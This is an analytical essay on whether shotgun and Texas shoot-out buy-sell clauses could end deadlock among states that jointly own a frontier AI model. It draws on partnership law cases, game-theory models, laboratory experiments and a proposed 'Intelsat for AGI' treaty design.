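# Shotgun and buy-sell clauses for a frontier AI model owned jointly by states

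## How a buy-sell clause works and what a joint AI project would own

A buy-sell clause is a contract term that ends joint ownership by having one owner buy the other's share. Two companies that set up a business together often agree on such a clause at the start. If they later fall out, one sells its share and leaves, the other keeps the whole business, and the procedure in the clause sets the price. Several writers have proposed that governments jointly fund, own and oversee the development of advanced AI, and those governments could fall out too. The question is whether a buy-sell clause could work between states that jointly own a frontier AI model (one at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time) and the computers that run it.

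A buy-sell clause in the form that companies use would probably not work for a frontier AI model owned jointly by states. The clause yields a fair price when two owners know the same things, can both pay and are both free to take over the asset, and states sharing a frontier model would rarely meet all three conditions. Simpler rights to leave, at a price or formula that the members agree on when they join, are more likely to work. No joint AI project of this kind exists, so the evidence has to come from business partnerships, laboratory experiments, past sales of strategic assets between states and published designs.

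### Deadlock

A deadlock occurs when the owners cannot reach the majority or unanimity that a vital decision requires. The danger is greatest when two owners hold equal shares, as Landeo and Spier (2013) observe in *Shotguns and Deadlocks*. Under American partnership law, the side that wants no change wins a tie, even when the change would benefit the business.

In one case, Matt Haley and Greg Talcott started a restaurant in Delaware and then formed a company, which each man half owned, to buy the land under it. Both personally guaranteed the company's $720,000 loan. When Talcott fired Haley from the restaurant, Haley tried to revoke its lease, but the company could act only by unanimous decision and Talcott would not agree. Their contract had an exit provision, but the Delaware court let Haley bypass it because using it would have left him liable for the loan. The court told the two men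 to draw up a plan for selling the property.

### The shotgun clause

Under a shotgun clause, one owner, the proposer, names a single price, and the other, the chooser, must either buy or sell at it. Children sharing a cake use the same rule when one cuts and the other picks. The Boston lawyer Francis Mastroianni describes the procedure for real estate ventures in the property news site GlobeSt (2016). Fleischer and Schneider (2012), in *Shoot-Out Clauses in Partnerships and Close Corporations*, add the variants that lawyers use elsewhere. The procedure usually runs as follows.

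1. A deadlock arises on one of the major decisions that the contract lists. Many contracts then require a period of negotiation or cooling off.
2. The proposer sends a written notice with its price. In a property venture the notice puts a value on the whole asset and works out what each share would bring if an outsider bought it.
3. The chooser has a fixed time to answer, typically 30 to 60 days, and elects to buy the proposer's share or to sell its own.
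4. If the chooser stays silent, the contract supplies an answer. Silence may count as accepting the offer, or the price may move in the proposer's favour.
5. The buyer puts down a deposit. Until the closing date the business carries on as usual, so that neither side can change what the share is worth.
6. The buyer pays and takes the share. A buyer that fails to pay typically loses its deposit, or has to let the seller buy instead at 5 to 10% below the named valuation, or both. If the seller backs out, the buyer can ask a court to enforce the sale.

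Two companies can count on a court for that last step. Two governments usually cannot, unless they have accepted some tribunal's authority beforehand.

The names of these devices vary between sources, which can confuse anyone who reads further. American courts have called the shotgun clause Russian roulette, a put-call option and a Texas shootout, and Fleischer and Schneider also find the names "Solomon's option" and "Chinese or Phoenician option". From here on, "shotgun clause" means the device just described, and "Texas shoot-out" means the bidding procedure that follows.

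### The Texas shoot-out

In a Texas shoot-out both owners bid, and the higher bidder buys the other out. Nadorff and McNeal (2020), in *Breaking Joint Venture Agreement Deadlocks*, drafted a model clause with a deadline at every stage:

1. An owner that sees a resolution fail, and thinks the venture cannot do without it, has 15 days to notify the other owner.
2. The two then have 15 days to settle the matter. If they fail, the first owner may ask an expert, whom both accepted in advance, to confirm within 30 days that the resolution really is essential.
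3. If the expert confirms it, the owners negotiate for 60 days, may go to a mediator for about 60 more, and then negotiate for another 30.
4. Either owner can then call a meeting of representatives with full power to settle, to take place within 15 days.
5. If the meeting fails, each representative hands the expert a sealed cash offer for the other's share by five o'clock on the next business day.
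6. The expert shows both offers to both sides, and the higher bidder must buy at the price it offered. If one bids 100 and the other 125, the second buys the first out for 125.

These stages take about 225 days if each runs to its limit, and nearly all of that time is spent trying to avoid the last one. Nadorff and McNeal chose long periods in the hope of a settlement. That may be sensible for an oil venture, but after seven months the owners of a frontier model could be bidding for something newer models had overtaken.

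Other versions change the bidding. The owners may bid in open rounds instead of sealed envelopes, with each offer beating the last by a set percentage, or the right to buy may go to the owner whose bid is closest to an expert's valuation. In what Nadorff and McNeal call a Dutch auction, each owner writes down the lowest price at which it would sell, and the owner with the higher price buys out the other at the lower price.

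### Put and call options

A put option is a right to make the other owner buy one's share, and a call option is a right to make the other owner sell. The parties agree on the price, or on a way of calculating it, in advance. Morehouse and Ormseth (2024), in *Joint Ventures*, a checklist for property lawyers, set out the points that such a right has to cover, which come in roughly this order:

1. The contract names the owner that holds the right and the period in which it may use it. Some rights last only for a set window, and some allow a single use.
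2. The holder gives notice that it is selling or buying.
3. A formula or an appraisal fixes the price. Commonly each side picks an appraiser, and if the two valuations differ by more than a threshold, say 5%, a third appraiser comes in.
4. The sale closes. A buyer that defaults often forfeits a deposit, and a court can hold a defaulting seller to the sale.

The weak point of an option to buy or sell at a formula price is the formula. Landeo and Spier note that it is unambiguous but can drift away from what the asset is worth. A formula based on book value, for instance, typically counts land at what the owners once paid for it. However, the option holder knows in advance whether it will buy or sell. A shotgun clause gives no such assurance, so an owner that triggers it in order to leave may end up owning everything. Fleischer and Schneider list this first among the clause's drawbacks. It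 could happen to a government that wanted to give up its part in an AI project.

Contracts can also mix the two approaches. In one such mix, which Fleischer and Schneider call the deterrent approach, a set procedure first establishes a fair value. The owner that did not start the process may then buy the other's stake at a discount to that value, for example 20%, or sell its own at an equal premium. The owner that starts the process therefore expects to lose money, which pushes both owners back towards negotiation.

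### Why the proposer names a fair price

Landeo and Spier explain the shotgun clause with the example of a firm that two owners hold in equal shares. The firm is worth $400 million while they are deadlocked and would be worth $500 million if either of them owned all of it, so the deadlock costs them $100 million. Under the clause, one owner has to name a price for a half share.

If the price is p, a chooser that buys pays p for full ownership of a firm worth 500, so it nets 500 − p. A chooser that sells gets p. The chooser will take the larger amount, so it will buy at any price below 250 and sell at any price above. The proposer gets the smaller amount, which is largest when the two are equal, at a price of 250.

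| Price named | What the chooser does | Chooser ends with | Proposer ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | Buys | 275 | 225 |
| 250 | Either | 250 | 250 |
| 275 | Sells | 275 | 225 |

A proposer that names a price of 225, hoping to buy the other half cheaply, ends up selling its own half for 225 instead. If it names 275, hoping to be bought out, it has to buy the other half for 275.

The sealed-bid version gives the same result. Neither owner would bid above 250, because an owner who won at 251 would be left with 249, but would have received 250 by losing to a bid of 250. The logic of the shotgun clause also holds for unequal shares, provided the proposer names a price per share. If one owner held 99 of 100 shares and the other held one, a fair split of the 500 would give them 495 and 5.

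A shotgun clause can affect the negotiated price even if neither owner triggers it. Without the clause, neither owner would sell for less than 200, which is half the value of the deadlocked firm, and neither would pay more than 300, which is the value of the whole firm minus the 200 it already has. They could settle on any price in between, and the more stubborn side might take most of the gain. With the clause, an owner that dislikes an offer can trigger it and expect 250, so the range narrows to 250. In practice owners rarely trigger the clause, partly for reasons to do with information, which the next section discusses.

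In *Valinote, John F. v. Ballis, Stephen R*, Judge Easterbrook (2002) wrote, in a line lawyers still quote, that the chance of having to take either side of the sale "keeps the first mover honest". The case also shows that the price can be negative. John Valinote and Stephen Ballis each held half of Omnibus Financial Group, a failing company that Valinote wanted to leave. Ballis triggered the buy-sell clause and named a price of −$1,581.29 for each 1%, or about −$79,000 for a half share. Valinote could have taken Ballis's half at that price, and Ballis would in effect have paid him to take it. He chose to sell his own half instead, and no money changed hands because the company owed him, on a loan, exactly the amount he would have had to pay.

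Omnibus later defaulted on a $200,000 bank debt that both men had guaranteed, and Valinote asked Ballis to cover Valinote's half. The court refused because the clause had transferred Valinote's share in the company and his obligations to it, but not his guarantee to the bank. Haley's exit provision had the same gap. A state that had guaranteed the loans for a shared data centre could sell its share and still owe the lenders, unless the treaty or the lenders released it.

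### What the example takes for granted

The result of 250 each depends on conditions, most of which Landeo and Spier state and then relax. Six of these conditions matter for a joint AI project.

1. There are two owners. Fleischer and Schneider say that the procedure can still work with more, if they fall into two groups with like interests, and that it otherwise becomes much more complicated.
2. Both owners know what the asset is worth, and know it equally well.
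3. Both have the money to buy at the price named. This can decide whether the clause is lawful at all. FGVW's *Russian Roulette and Texas Shoot-Out Clauses*, a German law firm's briefing, reports a 2013 ruling in which a Nuremberg court upheld shotgun clauses in principle for companies with two equal shareholders. The court added that a clause may be invalid if one of them could never have afforded to bid.
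4. Both could run the asset equally well alone.
5. Both care only about money. Neither would pay to hurt the other, and neither minds what the other does with the asset afterwards.
6. Either is free to buy. Fleischer and Schneider warn that an owner can abuse the clause when it knows that public law, such as a limit on foreign ownership, keeps the other from buying.

Landeo and Spier also assume that no outsider wants to buy the firm. This assumption is easier to accept for a frontier model, since few governments would let an outsider bid for it. The following sections examine whether a joint AI project would meet the six conditions.

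### Weights and compute

The first thing a joint AI project would own is the file containing the model's weights. These are the numbers the model learned in training, and together they make up the model. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model.

The second asset is compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Training is only part of the demand, because many recent models also use extra computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Location matters for any sale, because a data centre is in one country and subject to its laws, while the model is a file that can be in several places at once.

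### The most detailed design so far

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, written by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, specifies who would hold what in more detail than most proposals. MacAskill describes it as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication, and almost certainly wrong in its specifics. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The design is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental satellite organisation it draws on.

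It has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. The equity divides as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
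| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it does not attack the members or train very large models without the project's permission. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 arithmetic operations of training, though the project could change it. Countries in good standing split half of the 10% equally and the other half by population. Companies and individuals may own equity but have no vote.

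The organisation owns the models and contracts one or more companies to build them. A member therefore owns a share of the organisation, much as Valinote owned a share of Omnibus, and has no model of its own to sell. The share entitles it to a portion of the profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips. Half of the computing capacity is in the United States and half is on the territory of other founders, and the leadership of every founding member has access to switches that can shut the data centres down. If the technology allows it, the project encrypts the weights and gives each founder a part, so that decrypting them requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These arrangements are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI. They would also complicate a buyout, because a sale of equity would not by itself transfer the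 data centres on the seller's territory or its part of the weights.

Deadlock could arise only on major decisions, because the United States has 52% of the votes and decides ordinary matters alone. Major decisions include the choice of developer, limits on the values that the developer trains into the AI, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. They need two-thirds of the votes and, in the main proposal but not the draft treaty, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States can therefore block any major decision, and under the main proposal any four founders can block the United States.

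That is quite different from two owners with half each. The nearest equivalent would be a contest between the United States and the other founders acting together. This is conceivable, because MacAskill wants a group of democracies to form a coalition before it bargains with the United States. But one side would still hold more than three times the equity of the other.

The draft treaty has no article on withdrawal or buyout, although the original Intelsat had exit rules. A state that left would presumably become an outsider and might keep some benefits as a country in good standing, but the draft has no rule for what would happen to its equity. The members could not easily add a buy-sell clause once a quarrel had begun, because amending the treaty is a major decision and would need the same two-thirds majority that they had just failed to reach.

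## Naming a price when the owners know different things

In the example of the firm worth $500 million, the proposer names a fair price because both owners know the value. The owners of a frontier model would rarely be equally well informed about its value. A shotgun clause can still produce a fair price if the better-informed owner has to name it, but owners who are free to avoid the clause usually do. The state that hosts the laboratory would also probably be better able to run the model, as well as better informed, and its advantage in running the model is a reason to have another owner name the price.

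### Who would know what the model is worth

The company that runs the laboratory learns first what an unreleased model can do, and the state that hosts the laboratory is well placed to find out next. The company's staff see the test results, what the model costs to run and how the next training run is going. Other members of the project see what the treaty entitles them to, plus whatever the company chooses to tell them. If an American company won the contract to build the models in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would probably know more about them than New Zealand would, although both are founding members.

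Inspectors could narrow the gap, but much might still stay hidden. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had given METR access to internal data but then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. A host state could give a similar reason for withholding results from a partner that was about to leave and might build a rival model.

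### When only one owner knows

Landeo and Spier adapt their example to a case where one owner knows the firm's true value and the other knows only the odds. Under a single owner, the firm is now worth $250 million with probability 3/4 and $500 million with probability 1/4. The deadlock still costs $100 million, so the firm is worth $150 million or $400 million while the deadlock lasts.

If the uninformed owner has to name the price of a half share, it names 125, because that guarantees it 125 whatever the firm is worth. If the firm turns out to be worth 500, the informed owner buys at that price and keeps 375. Naming 250 would leave both owners with 250 if the firm is worth 500. But if the firm is worth only 250, the informed owner would sell, and the uninformed owner would be left with nothing after paying 250 for the other half. On average, a price of 250 brings the uninformed owner 62.5.

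An informed proposer, by contrast, does best by naming half the firm's true value, provided that the other owner buys at 125 and sells at 250. If the firm is worth 500 and the proposer names 125, the other owner buys and the proposer gets 125 instead of 250. If the firm is worth 250 and the proposer names 250, the other owner sells and the proposer nets nothing, because it pays 250 and ends up with a firm worth 250.

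| Who names the price | Value of the firm | Price of a half share | Informed owner ends with | Uninformed owner ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed owner | 250 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Informed owner | 500 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Uninformed owner | 250 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Uninformed owner | 500 | 125 | 375 | 125 |

The informed owner still comes out ahead on average when the owners submit sealed bids, as in a Texas shoot-out. The uninformed owner is afraid to bid above 125, because a winning bid of 130 would leave it with only 120 if the firm were worth 250. The informed owner expects this caution and bids less than 250 even when the firm is worth 500.

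### Why neither owner wants to go first

On these figures, each owner gets 156.25 on average if the informed owner proposes. If the uninformed owner proposes, it gets 125 on average and the informed owner gets 187.5. Each therefore wants the other to name the price, and the clause usually does not determine who must. *Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Buy-Sell Clauses* (de Frutos and Kittsteiner, 2006) mentions two Canadian partners who had signed such a clause and went to court in Ontario over which of them had to name the price.

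Owners can also negotiate without invoking the clause. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) examines what happens when an owner may make a plain offer, either only to buy or only to sell, instead of a shotgun offer. The other owner can refuse a plain offer, and the deadlock then continues.

A plain offer is attractive to the owner making it because a refusal would leave the deadlock in place. In the original example, where both owners know the value, the proposer gets 250 under the clause. If it instead makes a plain offer of 201 for the other half, the other owner should accept, since its share is worth only 200 while the deadlock lasts. The proposer then keeps 299. A shotgun offer gives up this leverage because it rules out continued deadlock.

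The difference is larger still for an uninformed owner, which can get at most 125 under the clause. It could instead offer to buy the other half for 75, or a penny more. If the firm is worth 250, the informed owner accepts, which leaves the uninformed owner with 175. If the firm is worth 500, the informed owner refuses, and the uninformed owner still has half of a deadlocked firm worth 400. Its average is 181.25. However, in one case out of four the deadlock continues and the two owners together lose 100. Brooks and colleagues prove that, in their model, an uninformed owner never triggers the clause by choice. The state that knew least about a shared AI model would therefore have no reason to trigger it.

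An informed owner does sometimes trigger the clause. In the general model, the value of the jointly owned firm can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Near the bottom of that range, the informed owner makes an ordinary offer to sell at a low price, and near the top it makes an ordinary offer to buy at a high one. The other owner often accepts, because the price is a believable sign of the value. In the middle, the other owner would refuse such offers too often, so the informed owner prefers to trigger the clause, which guarantees it half of the gain from sole ownership. When shares are equal, the formula implies that this middle range exists only if sole ownership adds less than about 0.36 to the firm's value. If sole ownership adds 0.1, the range runs from about 0.14 to 0.86. So a well-informed host state might well use the clause when it had little to gain from ending the deadlock, and avoid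 the clause when it had a lot to gain.

Brooks and colleagues also describe a company that went around its clause. The brewers Carlsberg and Scottish & Newcastle jointly owned Baltic Beverages Holding, which led the Russian beer market. Carlsberg wanted all of it, but triggering the clause would have meant offering a fair price, so it joined with Heineken and bid for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle. The chairman of the joint venture, who also worked for Scottish & Newcastle, complained that Carlsberg hoped to get the business "on the cheap". Scottish & Newcastle asked an arbitration tribunal to find a breach of contract, but accepted the takeover in April 2008, before the tribunal was due to rule. A government would have even more ways around a clause, since it could put pressure on its partner over trade or defence.

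Limited survey evidence points the same way. In 2007, the American association of real estate investment trusts, companies that own property for investors, asked its members about these clauses. All 33 that replied had them in their contracts, and 82% said they rarely or never used them. Brooks and colleagues point out that the answers do not show why. The owners may have preferred plain offers, or they may rarely have fallen out.

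### What people did when they could choose

To separate those explanations, Brooks and colleagues ran an experiment with 116 students at the University of Alberta. Each pair owned a business worth 150 or 400 tokens, with the same odds of 3/4 and 1/4, and sole ownership added 100. A computer formed new pairs in each of 16 rounds. One member made a single buy, sell or shotgun offer at one of six permitted prices, and the round ended when the other member answered. The students won about $17 each.

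| Who knew the value | Plain offers when the business was worth 150 / 400 | Pairs left in deadlock when it was worth 150 / 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 94% / 91% | 14% / 16% |
| Only the one answering | 84% / 84% | 24% / 51% |
| Only the one proposing | 62% / 72% | 26% / 39% |

Most proposers avoided the shotgun offer, regardless of what they knew. Proposers who alone knew the value used it most often, in 38% of cases when the value was low and 28% when it was high. The theory predicts that nobody would use it in this version of the game.

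The avoidance left some pairs in deadlock, including 15% of those with equal information, where the theory predicts none. Brooks and colleagues suspect that some students turned down offers they thought unfair. The deadlock rate was highest, at 51%, when the proposer was uninformed and the business was worth 400. Uninformed proposers most often offered to buy for 105, and the other student always refused that offer when the business was worth 400. Governments could make counter-offers, which these students could not, so the rates probably exaggerate how often states would fail to agree. The preference for plain offers is more likely to apply to states, because it follows from an incentive they would share.

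### Making the clause compulsory

If owners avoid the clause when it is optional, a contract could make it compulsory. Brooks and colleagues recommend compulsory clauses for owners of similar ability and similar means (what happens when one cannot afford to buy is a separate problem). Landeo and Spier then tested the compulsory version on 62 students, using the same values and six prices but requiring every proposer to make a shotgun offer. In some sessions the proposer knew the value, and in the others only the chooser did.

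| Proposer | Value under one owner | Average price named | Equal splits | Uninformed student's average takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 250 | 144 | 60% | 137 |
| Informed | 500 | 214 | 40% | 258 |
| Uninformed | 250 | 137 | 82% | 113 |
| Uninformed | 500 | 140 | 7% | 139 |

When the business was worth 500, requiring the informed student to propose raised the share of equal splits from 7% to 40% and nearly doubled the uninformed student's takings. Landeo and Spier's description of the informed proposers as generally truthful is a little generous, because their average price for this business was 214 rather than 250, and most splits were unequal. But informed proposers earned no more by misstating the value. They averaged 242, slightly less than the 250 that honest pricing should have brought them.

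The result may depend on the experiment having only two possible values. In theory, an informed proposer can also hide what it knows by naming the same average price whatever the value, and Brooks and colleagues note that this too can be a stable outcome. A frontier model's value could lie anywhere in a wide range, which would give the proposer more room to hide what it knows.

When judges in British Columbia order a shotgun sale, they normally require the owner best placed to judge the value to name the price. In one dispute over a restaurant, that meant the people who had been running it. Landeo and Spier prefer to let a court choose who names the price because the owners cannot always foresee, when they sign, which of them will know more. This would be easier to predict for a joint AI project, so a treaty could require the state hosting the laboratory to name the price.

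### The owner that knows more may also be able to do more

Such a rule would face a problem that Landeo and Spier themselves raise. The owner that knows more is often also better at running the business, and in that case it should not propose.

Suppose a firm is worth 500 to one owner and 400 to the other, and both know this. If the abler owner names the price, it can set it at 201. The other owner sells, because buying would leave it with only 199, and the abler owner keeps 299. If the less able owner names the price, it can set it at 249. The abler owner buys and keeps 251, so the split is almost equal. The less able owner should therefore name the price if the aim is to correct for unequal ability, but the informed owner should name it if the aim is to correct for unequal information.

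A host state would probably be both better informed and more capable of running the project, since it would have the test results and the engineers nearby. Brooks and colleagues found that an owner with both advantages wants to trigger the clause. In the outcome they study, it names a price that leaves the other owner with no more than its share was already worth in deadlock. The other owner would do better by making a plain offer to sell. Landeo and Spier advise owners who expect one side to have both advantages to consider a different way out of deadlock. This advice fits a joint AI project with one dominant host fairly well.

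### When the states want the model for different purposes

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm is worth the same to any owner able to run it. A model's value would also depend on which state owned it. One state might want it mainly for its intelligence agencies and another for its hospitals, and neither would know exactly what the other would pay. Economists call these private valuations, and they cause a different problem because the model may go to the owner that values it less.

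The economist Preston McAfee showed in 1992 that the price a proposer names depends on how much it values the firm. A proposer with a low valuation expects the other owner to value the firm more and buy, so it names a price above half of its own valuation. A proposer with a high valuation expects to buy, so it names a price below half. Only a proposer with a valuation in the middle names exactly half.

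A shotgun clause can give the firm to the owner that values it less, as a calculation based on an example in *The Texas Shoot-Out under Knightian Uncertainty* (Bauch and Riedel, 2022) shows. In the calculation, each owner's valuation of the whole firm is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1,000. A proposer that values the firm at 200 could name 100 for a half share and be sure of ending with 100. Its best price on average is 175, because there is a 65% chance that the other owner will buy at that price. But if the other owner values the firm at 300, it will sell for 175, because buying would leave it with 125, and the proposer will get the firm.

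De Frutos and Kittsteiner propose that the owners first bid for the right to be the chooser. The bids rise until one owner drops out and becomes the proposer, and the other pays it the final bid. Owners with very high or very low valuations bid the most, because they gain the most from choosing. The proposer can therefore infer that the other's valuation is more extreme than its own, but not in which direction. Because it is equally likely to buy or sell, it has no reason to distort its price and names half its true valuation. The firm then goes to the owner that values it more.

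A similar case arose in British cable television, where Comcast UK and Telewest each owned half of Cable London. Their buy-sell clause did not specify who should name the price. In August 1998 they agreed that Comcast, or its successor NTL, would do so by the end of September 1999. It named about £428 million in August 1999, and Telewest bought the other half. De Frutos and Kittsteiner believe that Telewest paid for the right to choose whether to buy or sell as part of a wider deal between the companies.

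The remedy works less well when one owner knows something that affects what the asset is worth to both. De Frutos and Kittsteiner modelled this case. The uninformed owner refuses to propose and prefers to go to court, which is assumed to set an average price and choose the buyer by lot. To avoid court, the informed owner proposes at once, but it hides part of what it knows. In their numerical example, it names one price for the lowest two-fifths of possible values and another for the highest two-fifths. The clause still comes close to the best possible total value, achieving 0.580, compared with 0.583 if the right owner always got the firm and 0.5 if a coin decided.

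That result is encouraging, but it depends on a court that both owners will obey. A treaty would have to give a tribunal the power to award the model to one owner at random, and the host would have to believe that the tribunal's order would be carried out on its own territory. Otherwise, the uninformed state could not make the host name a price first.

Unequal shares would add to the problem. *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, Moldovanu's survey of the theory, identifies them as the main obstacle to an efficient break-up when valuations are private. Unequal information becomes a major obstacle when each owner's valuation depends on what the other knows. In MacAskill's project, the United States would hold most of the equity, and the owners could have unequal information too.

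### When nobody can put odds on the value

The proposer in McAfee's model knows how likely each valuation is. A government might have no sensible way to assign probabilities to what another government would pay for a new kind of model. Surprisingly, this deeper uncertainty can improve the outcome.

Bauch and Riedel model a cautious proposer that considers a range of possible odds and prepares for the worst of them. Naming half of its own valuation protects it completely, because it ends up with the same amount whether the other owner buys or sells. In their example, put on the scale of 0 to 1,000, a proposer that thinks its estimate of the other's valuation could be off by up to 200 in either direction names exactly half whenever its own valuation is between 300 and 700. If the possible error reaches 500, it always names half, and the firm always goes to the owner that values it more.

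However, the same uncertainty makes owners less willing to trigger the clause. The proposer can expect little more than half its valuation, and the chooser still does at least as well. Bauch and Riedel see this as an advantage because it discourages owners from breaking up a business over a minor quarrel. It would give states already deadlocked over a frontier model another reason to wait.

Their theory also assumes that each owner knows what the asset is worth to itself, but owners may not know this about a model whose uses are still unclear. Oechssler and Roomets (2023), in *Dissolving an ambiguous partnership*, tested a case with similar uncertainty. They gave pairs drawn from 220 participants, mostly students at Heidelberg, joint ownership of an asset that would pay €20 or nothing. The payout depended on the colour of a marble drawn from a bag, and nobody knew the mix of colours in the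 bag. Each participant tried three ways of dissolving the partnership: the shotgun clause, a sealed-bid auction in which the winner paid the average of the two bids, and five minutes of free bargaining by chat.

The clause and the auction each gave the asset to the participant who valued it more in at most two-thirds of cases, compared with about half for a coin toss. The auction did somewhat better than the clause, and under both, misallocation wasted between 15% and 17% of the possible gain. Free bargaining did worse, ending without agreement in 32% of cases. Earlier experiments with similar rules, but without the unknown odds, had agreement rates above 90%. A fixed procedure may therefore be worth having when nobody can judge the value, even if it often picks the wrong buyer.

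### A price that goes out of date

Equal information on the day of the notice would still not be enough, because the value can change before the chooser has to answer. The chooser can wait to see whether it does, but the proposer cannot change its price.

Suppose that both owners think a model is worth 500, and the proposer names 250 for a half share. By the last day of the notice period, the value has either risen to 600 or fallen to 400, with equal odds. If it has risen, the chooser buys and ends up with 350, while the proposer gets 250. If it has fallen, the chooser sells for 250 and the proposer is left with 150. On average the chooser gets 300 and the proposer 200, and no other price would give the proposer a better average. A change of a fifth in the model's value therefore costs the proposer an average of 50, even though neither owner ever knew more than the other.

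Swings of that size are plausible for assets connected with AI. The financial site 24/7 Wall St. reported in December 2026 that the PHLX index of chip makers' shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Anthropic's announced valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion that September, equivalent to steady growth of more than 40% every two months. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. During the notice period, a rival's release could lower a shared model's value, and a discovery about what the model can do could raise it.

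A shorter notice period would reduce the chooser's advantage, but would leave less time to find the money. Landeo and Spier suggest other protections. The contract can require the better-informed owner to report any event that materially lowers the value. It can also promise the seller an extra payment if the buyer later resells at a higher price. Partnership law sometimes protects the seller too. In one New York case, an owner bought out its partner and then sold the company for two and a half times the stated valuation. The court held that the owner had a duty to tell its partner the truth about the value.

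These protections fit a frontier model badly. A government that had bought sole control would seldom resell it, so the extra payment might never be triggered. A duty to report would depend on the host's honesty about results that only the host could see. The owners could have a jointly appointed evaluator test the model immediately before anyone names a price, and again before the chooser answers. That would help only if the evaluator could report the full results to every owner, and METR's access to Anthropic did not allow such full reporting.

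### Why a market price would not settle the matter

Taking a price from the stock market or from a recent investment in a similar company would not avoid these problems. Investors in an AI company pay for its staff, its customers and the models it has yet to build, while the buyer of a joint project's assets might get only the weights and some data centres. Investors also rely mostly on public information, so their price would leave out the unreleased capabilities that give the host its advantage.

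A shareholder pays for a share of future profits, but a state might want the model to defend its networks against attack, analyse intelligence or avoid depending on a foreign supplier in a crisis. Those benefits do not reach shareholders as profit, so a share price mostly excludes them. A state would be willing to pay even more if it feared what the other owner would do with the model. An appraiser could add a sum for strategic value, but would need each government to reveal what the model was worth to it, and a government that expected to sell would have a reason to exaggerate.

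## Paying the price when some states are far richer

A shotgun clause protects the chooser only if the chooser can afford to buy. In a joint AI project, the United States could probably pay for the other members' shares, but those members would struggle to pay for its share. The United States could therefore name a price well below what the shares were worth and still end up as the buyer. Loans and longer deadlines would weaken this advantage, but the members would have to write them into the treaty at the start.

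### A low price that the poorer owner cannot accept

Landeo and Spier return to the firm that is worth $500 million to a single owner and $400 million in deadlock, but now one owner is rich and the other has little money. The rich owner names a price of $10 million for a half share worth $250 million. The poorer owner would net $490 million by buying at that price, but if it cannot raise the $10 million in time, it has to sell its own half for that amount. It would have been better off without the clause, because its half of the deadlocked firm is worth $200 million.

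The rich owner does best by naming the lowest price that the poorer owner cannot afford. If the poorer owner could borrow at most 100, a price of 101 would force it to sell, and the rich owner would keep 399 after paying. The price therefore depends on how much the poorer owner can borrow, until that amount reaches the fair price of 250.

The poorer owner can defend itself by triggering the clause first. If it names a price of 249, the rich owner gets 251 by buying and 249 by selling, so it should buy. However, the rich owner might choose to sell, knowing that the poorer owner cannot pay. Some contracts let the rich owner respond to that default by buying at a 10% discount, for about 224, so it would do better to choose to sell and wait for the default. A contract could instead cancel the offer if the proposer defaults, but that would put both owners back in deadlock. Even 224 is far better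 than 10, so an owner short of money has good reason to trigger the clause first.

### The state that can do more with the model

Unequal ability lowers the price even when both sides have plenty of money. In the earlier example of a firm worth 500 to one owner and 400 to the other, the abler owner could buy the other half for 201 and keep a net 299. Each owner does better by being the one who names the price, so Landeo and Spier call such owners "trigger happy". States that expected a quarrel might race to use the clause, whereas unequal information would make them hold back.

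A state's ability to use and improve a frontier model depends largely on its compute and engineers. A state with few chips could own the weights and still be unable to serve many users or train a successor. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. According to the data it used, in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 between them. Four of those six, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Germany, are founding members in MacAskill's design.

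Suppose a model is worth $1 trillion to the United States, which owns 52% of it, but only $400 billion to the other members, because they lack the chips to use it fully. At any price that values the whole model at more than $400 billion, the others would rather sell than buy. The United States could name a price just above that and pay about $192 billion for their 48%, which would be worth $480 billion to the United States.

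The gap in ability could narrow. Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle-sized powers could reach the frontier together. They expect five planned European "gigafactories" to have more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, and they count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. Their forecast may be optimistic because they are arguing for a joint project. Even if the sites open on time, half a million chips would be a modest number compared with what the United States already had in 2025.

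The sealed bids of a Texas shoot-out solve neither problem. In Landeo and Spier's example, the less able owner bids no more than 200, so the abler owner can win with 201 and again keep 299. If one owner can raise only 10, the other can win with 11.

### What a buyout would cost

If the whole project were worth, for illustration, $1 trillion, the United States would need $480 billion to buy out the other states. Those states, which together have less money, would need $520 billion to buy out the United States.

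American companies alone expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Abecassis and colleagues, so $480 billion is less than two years of that spending. The American government would still have to get the money from Congress or from the companies, but American investors already commit sums in that range to AI. The European Union committed a little over €20 billion to shared AI computing sites. If the eight other founders split the $520 billion equally, each would owe $65 billion, so New Zealand would owe as much as Japan.

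A shortage of money would lower the price, as in the two-owner example. Suppose the other members could raise $104 billion between them, enough to buy the United States' 52% at $2 billion for each 1%. If the United States named a price slightly above that, the others could not buy, and it would get their 48% for about $96 billion, a fifth of what the shares were worth.

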